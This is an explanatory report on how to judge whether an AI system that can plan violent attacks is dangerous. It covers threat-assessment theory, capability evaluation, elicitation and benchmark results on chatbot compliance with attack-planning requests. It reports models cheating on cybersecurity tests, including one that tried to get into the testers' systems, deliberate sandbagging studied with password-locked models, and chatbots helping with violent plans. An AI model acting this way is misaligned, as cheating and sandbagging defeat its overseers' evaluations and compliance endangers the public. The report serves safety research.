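# Capability and Intent in AI-Enabled Violence: When an AI That Can Plan an Attack Should Count as Dangerous

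## Capability, intent and opportunity in judging a threat

AI-enabled violence is violence that somebody plans, prepares or carries out with the help of an artificial intelligence system. The help might be a few paragraphs of advice, a complete written plan, or work that the system does on its own over several hours. Governments and AI companies want to know in advance which systems make such violence more likely, and they call those systems "dangerous". The word covers quite different situations. One model can write a plan for an attack but always refuses. Another refuses most people but helps a few. A third writes useless plans for anyone who asks.

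Threat assessors faced a version of this problem long before AI. They divided danger into capability (what someone is able to do), intent (what that person means to do) and opportunity (whether they will get the chance to do it). This division works best when the same party has both the capability and the intent, which is no longer the case when a person who intends harm relies on an AI's ability to plan.

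### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published a paper on the Cold War arms race that contained a short equation:

$$\text{Threat-Perception} = \text{Estimated Capability} \times \text{Estimated Intent}$$

Because the equation multiplies capability by intent, a rival counts as no threat if it has a huge arsenal but no wish to use it, or if it is hostile but has no weapons. The intelligence scholar Richard Betts later wrote that "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces a common saying among defence analysts to Singer's paper and recalls that Singer wanted to use the equation for disarmament. Singer proposed that states reduce their capability by handing their weapons to the United Nations. According to Greenhough, the Cold War threat instead fell to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet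 Union fell. The threat perhaps didn't fall all the way to zero, but the example shows that a threat can shrink greatly while the weapons remain in place.

Singer's terms, capability and intent, are estimates, and their product is a perceived threat, so a government can misjudge a rival on both counts. The idea was not new when Singer published it in 1958. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, found the same pairing in declassified American and British assessments of the Soviet Union from the late 1940s, and concluded that Singer had written down what intelligence agencies already did. Vandepeer does not suggest that analysts ever multiplied real numbers, and the equation is closer to a checklist. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism police site, still lists terrorist capabilities and intentions among the factors behind the national threat level, along with timescale and the available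 intelligence.

Later writers added a third term, opportunity. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* cites a definition by Little and Rogova in which a threat is the product of capability, opportunity and intent. Opportunity is anything about the situation that lets an able and willing person act, such as access to the target or a gap in its protection. Detectives use a similar trio, "means, motive and opportunity", but Vandepeer points out that they mostly use it to find out who committed a past crime. A threat assessor has no crime to start from and may be assessing someone who will never commit one.

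Vandepeer's main criticism is that the model is too simple for anyone other than a state. Analysts can count an army's troops and weapons, but they would have had little to measure before four men attacked London's public transport in July 2005 with home-made bombs. Fifty-six people died. People who might misuse AI are often more like those four men than like the Soviet Union, so the model is also too simple for judging the threat they pose.

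### Making a threat and posing one

Intent is harder to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995), a short guide for American police, warned against relying on what people say to judge it, because making a threat is different from posing one. Some people who make threats do pose them, but many are venting or trying to frighten someone, and some people who pose a grave threat never make one.

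Fein and Vossekuil (2000), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, reported on a study of all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or to have approached one in order to attack, between 1949 and 1996. None of the 43 assassins and attackers in this group had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Among all 83, fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or warned a law enforcement agency. Yet about two-thirds had said something to friends or family, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack, and the target would not have seen these signs.

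This is strong evidence that the absence of a threat does not rule out an attack. It is much weaker evidence about people who do make threats, because the study began with attackers and worked backwards. It therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of people who made threats would have gone on to attack, and Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a prompt response may have stopped some of them.

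They answer "who is dangerous?" in two steps. They imagine a man serving several life sentences for killing bank customers during a robbery. He is plainly dangerous, but to judge whether he is a danger to a state governor, an investigator asks whether he has a motive to attack the governor and, if so, what ability he has now or could soon acquire. Both motive and ability can change. Fein and colleagues had already described violence as the product of a person, a trigger and a setting that permits it, and had told investigators to look for behaviour linked to an attack, such as following a target or practising with weapons.

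A request typed into an AI system is speech, and the provider usually sees little else from the user. Its tone can mislead, because someone who writes an ugly message may be venting, while someone who writes a calm and courteous one may have been preparing an attack for months.

### The machine in between

A *chat model* is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. Without safeguards, it would answer a request for an attack plan much as it answers a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add *refusal training*, which often uses examples of good and bad replies to make the model tend to decline certain requests. They also add other safeguards, such as filters that block some messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with parts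 such as a content filter and a user interface. The same model can be used in systems with strict safeguards and in systems with lax ones.

Refusal training changes what a model tends to do, but may leave what it can do largely intact. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that could tell someone how to make a biological weapon but refrains. A model's *capability* is roughly what it would succeed at if it tried. Its *disposition*, which many papers call propensity, is how it tends to behave, including whether it complies or refuses.

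An *agent* is a model that repeatedly takes a step and checks the result until a task is done. A chat model becomes an agent through its *scaffold*, the software around it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaffolding as tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, together with the code that connects them to the model. A chat model can only give its user text. An agent may be able to look things up, send messages or buy things with much less human supervision, so it can take some of the steps that a person would otherwise have to take.

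An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes it as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify to change how it behaves. The developer cannot recall the model, and no provider monitors how people use their own copies.

### Whose intent, whose capability?

"Intent" can refer to at least three things: the user's aim, the model's disposition, or the developer's purpose. The user's aim is closest to what Singer and the Secret Service researchers meant. The developer usually wanted to build a general assistant and had no attack in mind, but that purpose is a poor guide to danger because general training can produce harmful abilities that nobody sought.

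The difference between capability and intent is clearest in a scheme for reporting risks from AI companies' internal use of their own models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) applies means, motive and opportunity twice, once to a model that misbehaves on its own and once to an employee who misuses one. Evidence of the model's motive comes from tests that offer it a tempting chance to misbehave, logs of past misbehaviour and study of its internal workings. Evidence of the employee's motive comes from security vetting and records of violations. Evidence about means also differs, because what matters for the employee is how much more the internal model helps than a public one would. A company can't use tests of the model, however many it runs, to judge what the employee wants, or a background check on the employee to judge the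 model.

Capability splits as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts this schematically:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}},\, C_{\text{AI}},\, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user,eff}}$ is what a person can do with assistance, $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do alone, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the AI can do, and $X$ is the outside access available to them, such as tools or information. The form of the function $f$ is unknown, and assistance does not always help, since bad advice can leave a person worse off than no advice. The formula is useful mainly for showing that a test of the model does not directly measure $C_{\text{user,eff}}$.

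The same work observes that misuse does not require a malfunction. A model can be useful to an attacker because it does exactly what its user wants.

### Separating the tests

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave AI developers an early and clear version of the distinction between ability and tendency. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They proposed two families of tests. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Alignment evaluations would test whether it has the propensity to cause such harm. The second family includes tests of whether a model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous abilities, so the paper treats refusal as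 a matter of disposition.

Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. In Singer's terms, this means assuming maximum intent and assessing only capability. That is a sensible way to decide how much protection a model needs before anyone knows who will use it, but it does not predict whether harm will occur. Shevlane and colleagues note that risk also depends on factors beyond the AI system, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups intent on extreme harm often fail.

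The rule is probably also less useful for smaller-scale harm. Very few people or tools could contribute much to killing tens of thousands, but a great many could contribute something to an attack on one person. A standard that counts all of them as highly dangerous doesn't distinguish between them.

### One request, four people

Suppose four people send the same chat model an identical message asking for a plan to attack a crowded public building. The model's capability is the same in each case. If it has only the message to go on, it has no basis for treating the four people differently.

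The first is a novelist. The plan has to convince readers, but whether it would work in reality hardly matters. A vague answer may be as useful as an exact one, and a refusal delays the novelist a little. The chance of harm is close to zero unless the text reaches someone else.

The second trains police officers and wants a realistic exercise. This is the difficult case for a developer because accuracy does matter here, and a plan realistic enough for training may also work in a real attack. The trainer wants to protect people and probably has the experience to spot mistakes that a beginner would miss.

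An angry teenager sends the third request. They may be venting, or may be half-serious and undecided, and that could change within a week. The teenager probably lacks most of what an attack needs, including money, skill and patience. This makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it still could, since some attacks need very little. An adult who notices can change the outcome, but a bare refusal alerts nobody, so what happens around the teenager may matter more than the text of the reply.

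The fourth request comes from an organised group that has people, funds and a firm intent to attack. If it also has competent planners, the model adds little, but planning may be the one thing the group lacks. Such a group also has the most reason to hide its purpose and the most resources to look for another source, such as an open-weight model, if the first model refuses.

Any of the four could add "I am writing a novel", and in one case it would be true. The Secret Service found that a person can pose a threat without making one. A person can also pose a threat while giving a harmless reason.

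### Three conditions for harm

For an AI model to help bring about an attack of this kind, somebody with harmful aims has to ask, the model has to comply, and the help has to lead to success. Written as probabilities, for a given person over a given period:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{ask}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{ask}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{ask, comply})$$

The upright bar means "given that", and "ask" means a request made with a harmful aim. As in Singer's equation, if any term is zero, the product is zero. The user's intent belongs to the first term, and the model's disposition and the safeguards around it belong to the second. The model's capability enters only in the third, combined with the user's own ability, opportunity, and every practical obstacle to turning a document into an attack. The terms are hard to estimate reliably, but we can usually tell which one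 a piece of evidence is about. For example, a test of whether a model refuses bears on the second term, while a test of whether it can write a sound plan bears on part of the third.

Some of the attacks counted in that product would have happened without the model. The organised group might have succeeded with its own planners, so the model's contribution, its *uplift*, is the difference between how far the group gets with the model and how far it would have got by other means. The product also covers only misuse. If a model does harm that no user asked for, there is no malicious request to count, so the model's own disposition has to replace the user's intent in the calculation.

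The conditions attached to the later terms matter because people with harmful aims are not a random sample of those who ask. Multiplying by the refusal rate for ordinary users, or the success rate for average ones, would therefore be a mistake. The people with the skill and persistence to get an answer out of a model that tends to refuse may well be the ones best able to use it, and refusals that turn away the teenager may do little to stop the group.

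## What it means to say that an AI is able to do something

A developer can ask its model for an attack plan and have experts grade it, but this doesn't directly measure what the model can do. A refusal shows only what the model tends to do, and a bad plan may result from a badly worded request. To interpret such a test, we need a more exact definition of "able".

### Succeeding if it tried

The rough definition of capability as what a model would succeed at if it tried is similar to an account of human abilities that goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted this *conditional account* to AI. On their version, a model is able to do X if, under some conditions, its attempts at X reliably succeed over a suitable range of tasks. The conditions include the wording of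 the request, the settings that control how the model picks its words, and any tools around it. They count only the trained network as the model, so a content filter is also one of the conditions.

They do not use the following notation, but it captures the idea. Write $B$ for the conditions and $\delta$ for the reliability we require. Then a model is able to do X in conditions $B$ if

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{try}, B) \ge \delta$$

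A test, however, usually reports how often the model succeeds overall. If we ignore accidental successes, that is

$$P(\text{success} \mid B) = P(\text{try} \mid B) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{try}, B)$$

A model can score low because it doesn't attempt the task or because its attempts fail. Harding and Sharadin suggest that including a few worked examples in the request helps partly by making a model more likely to attempt the task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

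Harding and Sharadin define "trying" by a test of behaviour, which does not require that the model want anything. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when a tester alters something that matters to X, and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24 and the same answer when "+" becomes "plus". If the user had first told it to reply "57" to everything, the answer would still be correct, but it would not be an attempt at addition because it would not change with the numbers. A plan for attacking one building should likewise change if the tester substitutes a very different building. A stock passage about attacks in general would stay the same, so it would not count as an attempt to plan one.

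The test is rough, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, and partial refusals are a particular problem. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used a second model to remove refusals before scoring the remaining answers. At first, the second model also removed replies that declined a request but gave general information about the topic, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to keep those replies. Keeping them makes sense if the aim is to find any harmful content, but a tester who marked such a reply as a failed attempt at a complete plan would underestimate what the model can do.

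### How reliable is reliable?

A program that prints random characters could, by luck, print a flawless attack plan. Nobody would call it capable of planning, which is why the definition requires reliable success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by defining capability as a chance of success on a task that exceeds a chosen threshold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule and counted a model as able to do a task if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts.

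No single value of $\delta$ suits every purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities we may care about any situation in which the model succeeds. It also matters whether the user can recognise a good answer. If a model produces a sound plan one time in ten, someone who asks 20 times has about an 88% chance of receiving at least one. An experienced planner might pick it out, but a beginner would have 20 plans, most of them bad, and no good way to choose between them.

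The tester also has to decide what counts as success. A model could reliably write plans that would convince a novel's readers but be very bad at writing plans that would work. Experts who grade written plans can check for errors and omissions, but they may miss what would go wrong in practice.

Memorisation causes a similar problem. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had memorised much of a public dataset used to test causal reasoning. Its correct answers on it were therefore poor evidence that it could reason about new cases. Similarly, a model that recites an account of a past attack has not shown that it can plan a new one, although the account might still be useful to someone.

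### Refusal and ignorance

Linguists and cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what someone is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. An expert who can spot a forged vase still has that ability in a dim room, even while getting every vase wrong.

Philosophers who study dispositions, lasting properties such as fragility, say that a disposition is *masked* when something prevents it from having its usual effect. A vase in thick bubble wrap is still fragile, but it won't break if someone drops it, because the wrapping masks its fragility. Harding and Sharadin apply the term to an imaginary content filter that catches every harmful output. The model together with the filter cannot deliver a harmful answer to a user, but the model on its own still can.

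Refusal training can be said to mask an ability rather than remove it, though the comparison with wrapping is looser because the training changes the model itself. Harding and Sharadin think the model usually keeps its ability but less often tries to do harmful things, partly because the training changes the model relatively little and a small amount of further training can easily undo it.

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ greatly in capability. Suppose both answer "I can't help with that". If developers stop them from refusing, the first writes a competent plan, while the second writes nonsense because it has seen almost nothing about the subject.

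Harding and Sharadin admit that perfect refusal training would be a problem for their account. If no request could get a model to produce hate speech, most people would probably say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One fix is to require that some action leading to success be realistically available to the model, meaning that the model has an appreciable chance of taking it. Perfect refusal training is still hypothetical, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they had examined.

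Frequent refusals also make a model's abilities hard to measure. If a model declines 99% of requests for a plan, its overall score cannot exceed 1%, however capable it is. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that are not attempts, which would remove the refusals. But they warn against drawing conclusions from a model that attempts only a narrow range of tasks, since those may be the easy or harmless ones. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), some altered models refused nearly everything that touched on harmful content, even requests to recognise it or explain why it was harmful. The researchers had to get past these refusals to tell whether the models still had the underlying abilities.

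Developers often run dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model without refusal training, which they may call a *helpful-only* model. The results indicate what the released model could do if its safeguards failed or, for an open-weight model, if someone trained the refusals away.

### Fifty failures

Even when a model does not refuse a task, its failures are weaker evidence about its ability than its successes are. A few genuine successes are enough to show that it can do the task under the test conditions, but a model that has failed any number of times might still succeed on another attempt.

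Suppose testers ask a model for a sound plan 50 times and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians set this equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

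If an AI fails all 50 attempts at a task, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 6% (3 divided by 50), with 95% confidence. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were higher than 6%, 50 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. A 6% rate is not small for someone patient, since 50 more attempts at that rate would bring at least one success about 95% of the time.

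AISI usually ran each task ten times per model for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If a model fails a task all ten times, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 26%. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower that limit to one in a thousand. The usual error bar doesn't show this uncertainty, because it has zero width when every attempt fails.

The limit also applies only to the testers' set-up. If all 50 attempts used the same clumsy instructions, they provide almost no evidence of how well the model would do with better ones.

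Successes need checking too, because a success is evidence of an ability only if the model used that ability to achieve it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model AISI had examined for cheating tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI reads the records of its tests by hand so that successful cheating doesn't inflate its published results.

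### How far elicitation moves a score

Testers try to reduce misleading failures through *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists methods such as giving the model better instructions, giving it access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and placing it in a scaffold. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

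McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured the effect of letting models work for longer. They counted the work in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. On five sets of test problems, they compared models' results under the largest token limit that testers typically allow with results under a larger one, and averaged the gain over six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

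| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

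The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Still, on some tests models showed much more ability when given more than the usual budget, while on HealthBench a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also found that a much larger budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. When a larger budget barely raises a score, that is some evidence of a real limit, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools or methods might still have raised it.

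McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points across tests. The gain sometimes depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. Someone planning an attack rarely has anyone to confirm that a plan is right before trying it, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to misuse. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was correct.

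Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets and solved harder problems. A developer that keeps using the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last. None of these tests involves planning violence, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for that task.

### Models that hold back

Elicitation is harder if a model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that it had no evidence of any model trying to do it without being told.

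*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on purpose. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password, so that the team could prove the ability was still there. The other three were honest, although some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without retraining any of the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

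The sandbagging models were hard to detect because they had learned to imitate a weaker model. This is awkward for the conditional account because a good imitation of a weak attempt would probably pass Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. Its answers would change with the question, just as a weak model's do.

In a second round, the testers could train the models on correct answers. A single worked example from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. One example is very little to learn a skill from, so the models almost certainly had the ability already. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. The method is much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a capability test, because the tester mainly needs to know the model's best score, and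 Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training.

This method would be harder to apply to attack planning. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers, whereas an expert would have to write a correct example of an attack plan and then keep it secret. The researchers also deliberately trained their models to underperform, starting from the same base model each time. A model that underperformed without such training might be easier or harder to deal with.

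Their results also qualify the case for testing models without refusal training, because a model that no longer refuses may still perform below its ability. Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing did not recover their hidden performance, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it might even teach a model to replace open refusals with covertly poor answers. *The Elicitation Game*, an earlier study of models with passwords, had more success. Many methods recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction. On programming tasks, only further training worked on the most resistant models, and training against refusals was one of the kinds that did. The two studies hid the abilities in different ways, which may explain the difference.

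Psychologists can catch some patients who fake an impairment by looking for test scores below chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a person who knows nothing should score about 25%. Someone who scores 5% on a long test must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so their scores did not reveal that they were underperforming on purpose. Larger models might behave differently.

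### "It could do it with enough help"

Good elicitation gives a model better instructions, more time and more tools. A sceptic could object that if a system is "capable" of a task whenever some set of conditions leads to success, however much help those conditions include, then every system seems capable of everything. For example, a word processor can produce an excellent attack plan if an expert types one into it.

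The conditional account handles the simplest version of this problem. If a request already contains the plan and the model repeats it, the best explanation is that the model is copying and has not tried to plan anything, so its success doesn't count. Partial help is harder to judge. If an experienced planner corrects each of the model's mistakes until the plan is sound, the model has contributed something, but there is no obvious point at which the plan stops being its work and becomes the planner's.

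A claim that an AI can do something should state what help the model had. "This model can plan an attack" is incomplete, just as "she can lift it" is if we don't know whether she has a crane. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a tester should specify, including the exact version of the model, the settings, the tools, the budget and the way of prompting. For attack planning, the list should also include what the human helper knew and did. A complete claim might be that a given model, with web search, ten million tokens and no expert help, wrote a sound plan in eight of ten attempts. That could be true even if the model could not do the same without web search.

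Any claim about what a model can do must also take further training into account, since with enough of it almost any model could learn almost anything. Harding and Sharadin argue that a model that succeeds after very little extra training probably had the ability already, and that the computing power required roughly measures how hard the ability was to bring out.

Which test conditions matter depends on who might misuse the model. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A test with a huge budget and expert prompting is a reasonable guide to what a well-funded group could get from the model, but it would overstate what a teenager with a free account could get. Whether either could carry out the resulting plan is a separate question, which researchers study by comparing people with and without AI assistance.

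Published research often leaves out the test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of academic papers that tested language models. They estimate that about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off, but only about a fifth of the full papers on such models reported whether it was on.

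## What AI models do when asked to help with violence

Testers who measure capability try to get past a model's refusals, but someone using a released chatbot has to contend with them. *Compliance* means giving the help the user asked for, so compliance with a harmful request is the unsafe outcome. It is a disposition that varies with the situation. A model may refuse a question and then answer it when the user rewords it, gives another reason for asking, raises it late in a long conversation, or uses a product with laxer filters.

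Developers test for this themselves and describe some of the results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models, but the cards are hard to compare. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of disallowed content and that Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario for testers. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards. Two non-profits published comparisons in 2026, one of 27 models and the other of ten popular chatbots.

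### Between refusing and helping

A *full refusal* gives the user none of the requested help. A *redirection* also withholds it but offers something else, such as a crisis line number. *Hedged compliance*, a term from Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), means the model opens with a refusal and then supplies the content. *Full help* means the model supplies the content without objecting.

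Hedged compliance suggests that the model detected the problem, but the warning doesn't make the content less useful to an attacker. Hedged responses are also easy to miscount as refusals. In Tech Against Terrorism's results, 57% of responses were full refusals and 15% were hedged, so a program that checked only the start of each response would have put the refusal rate at 72%.

Refusals also differ. In the study of ten chatbots, according to an account republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Snapchat's My AI gave short refusals that ended the discussion without explanation. Anthropic's Claude said that the user might be considering an attack and tried to discourage it. A novelist would probably find the second kind of refusal more annoying, but it might be much better for an angry and undecided teenager. We can't learn that from the study, because its users were researchers posing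 as teenagers.

### Twenty-seven models

Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark on 1 July 2026. Its researchers listed 151 ways terrorists might misuse AI, tested 26 of them, and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight. The other four were closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own computers and can restrict or withdraw it. Each test was a single question in English, and the testers did not follow up or try again after a refusal.

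The graders judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help that a web search would not easily find. Of the 43% of responses that were not full refusals, roughly a quarter therefore contained little of use to an attacker.

The averages include two open-weight models whose refusal training third parties had removed. These two models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model received the same number of requests, excluding these two would raise the rate of full refusals only from 57% to about 61%, so they do not explain the overall result.

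Refusal rates varied a lot by topic. Models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but only about a third of those concerning edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests on operational security (how to avoid detection), agentic planning and autonomous operations. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

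Part of this unevenness may be sensible. Most people who ask a chatbot about knives want to cook or go camping, and a knife attack needs so little planning that a model can't help much. The same reasoning doesn't apply to improvised chemical weapons, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make one and technical knowledge matters much more.

Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed was not what separated the safer models from the less safe ones. The test included only four closed models, so the evidence for that is weak, but Falcon3's high rank does show that an open-weight model can refuse well as released. The exact order deserves little weight because each model gave only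 about 92 responses, which leaves a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way.

### A change of stated purpose

The testers wrote three versions of each request with the same technical content. The user said they wanted to cause harm in one version, gave no purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third. Models complied with 17% of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those in which the user claimed to be a researcher.

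Some difference in how models respond to the same request is reasonable. A chemistry teacher would also answer a colleague's question but turn away someone who asked it while threatening to hurt people. But the teacher can usually find out who is asking, while a chatbot often has only the user's word. Hadley attributes the difference in models' responses to safety training that aims to make them help genuine researchers and refuse malicious users, two goals that conflict when a dangerous request comes with a respectable reason.

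The 42% figure is probably more relevant for estimating misuse. The 17% applies to attackers who state their intent, and an attacker who expects a refusal has a reason to lie. In the formula for harm, the probability of compliance, $P(\text{comply} \mid \text{ask})$, should therefore reflect what attackers would actually type. Whether a model could work out a user's real aims from other evidence is a separate problem.

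Neither figure shows how often a persistent user would eventually get help. If a model complies with 42% of requests, it might have a 42% chance of answering each one, or it might always answer the same 42% and refuse the rest. Asking again would help only in the first case. The benchmark can't distinguish the two because the testers asked each question once. People can also choose between products, so someone looking for help may end up with the most permissive model instead of an average one.

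### Compared with a web search

Critics of studies like this often object that the information was already on the internet, so Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' responses with public material. It ran automated web searches equivalent to its requests, gathered what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, and graded how much further each response went. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. The graders judged that nine gave at least one that was accurate and specific enough to act on.

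Comparing a model's answer with what a search turns up is better than counting every answer about a weapon as dangerous, but nobody in the study tried to use either text. A beginner would probably find less than a competent searcher, so the model may help a beginner more than the comparison suggests. It might also add nothing, if the beginner can't follow either text. And because software did the searching and collecting, the baseline may be better than what most people would manage with a search engine.

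The counts of 15 and nine models also depend on how much the testers asked, since a model that rarely gives such answers is more likely to give at least one in a longer test. They show that these failures were widespread, but they are weak evidence of how often each model fails. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained whole plots, rather than single answers, in separate covert tests.

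Tech Against Terrorism says its results are a deliberately conservative lower bound and the real risk is higher. This is likely for determined users, because they can reword their requests and keep trying. It is less certain for other users, because popular products may have filters that the tested models lacked, and a longer conversation gives a model more evidence of what the user wants.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old

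The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test finished products for *Killer Apps*, a study published on 11 March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and tried ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

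The researchers ran nine scenarios set in the United States and nine in Ireland between 5 November and 11 December 2025. The scenarios included school attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the researchers planted clues to the supposed attacker's motives, such as racist remarks and the vocabulary of "incels", an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. In each scenario, the user then asked two questions about locations and two about weapons, which produced 72 scored responses for each chatbot and 720 in all.

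Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. Perplexity assisted in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. The other two, My AI and Claude, refused 54% and 68% of the time, according to Briefly's *Most chatbots will help plan school shootings*. Claude still assisted in 31% of its responses, a figure that Voronoi, a data graphics site, took from the same study.

With 72 responses each, the gap between My AI's and Claude's refusal rates could be chance. My AI's true rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 65%, and Claude's from about 57% to 78%. The actual uncertainty is larger, because questions from the same scenario are not independent. Perplexity never refused, and its gap from the other two is too large to be chance.

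Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. If the discouragement and refusal rates both cover all 72 responses, Claude discouraged violence in 55 and refused in 49. Only one response was neither a refusal nor counted as assistance, so in at least five responses Claude must have argued against violence while giving information that the researchers considered useful for it. Those responses resemble what Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance.

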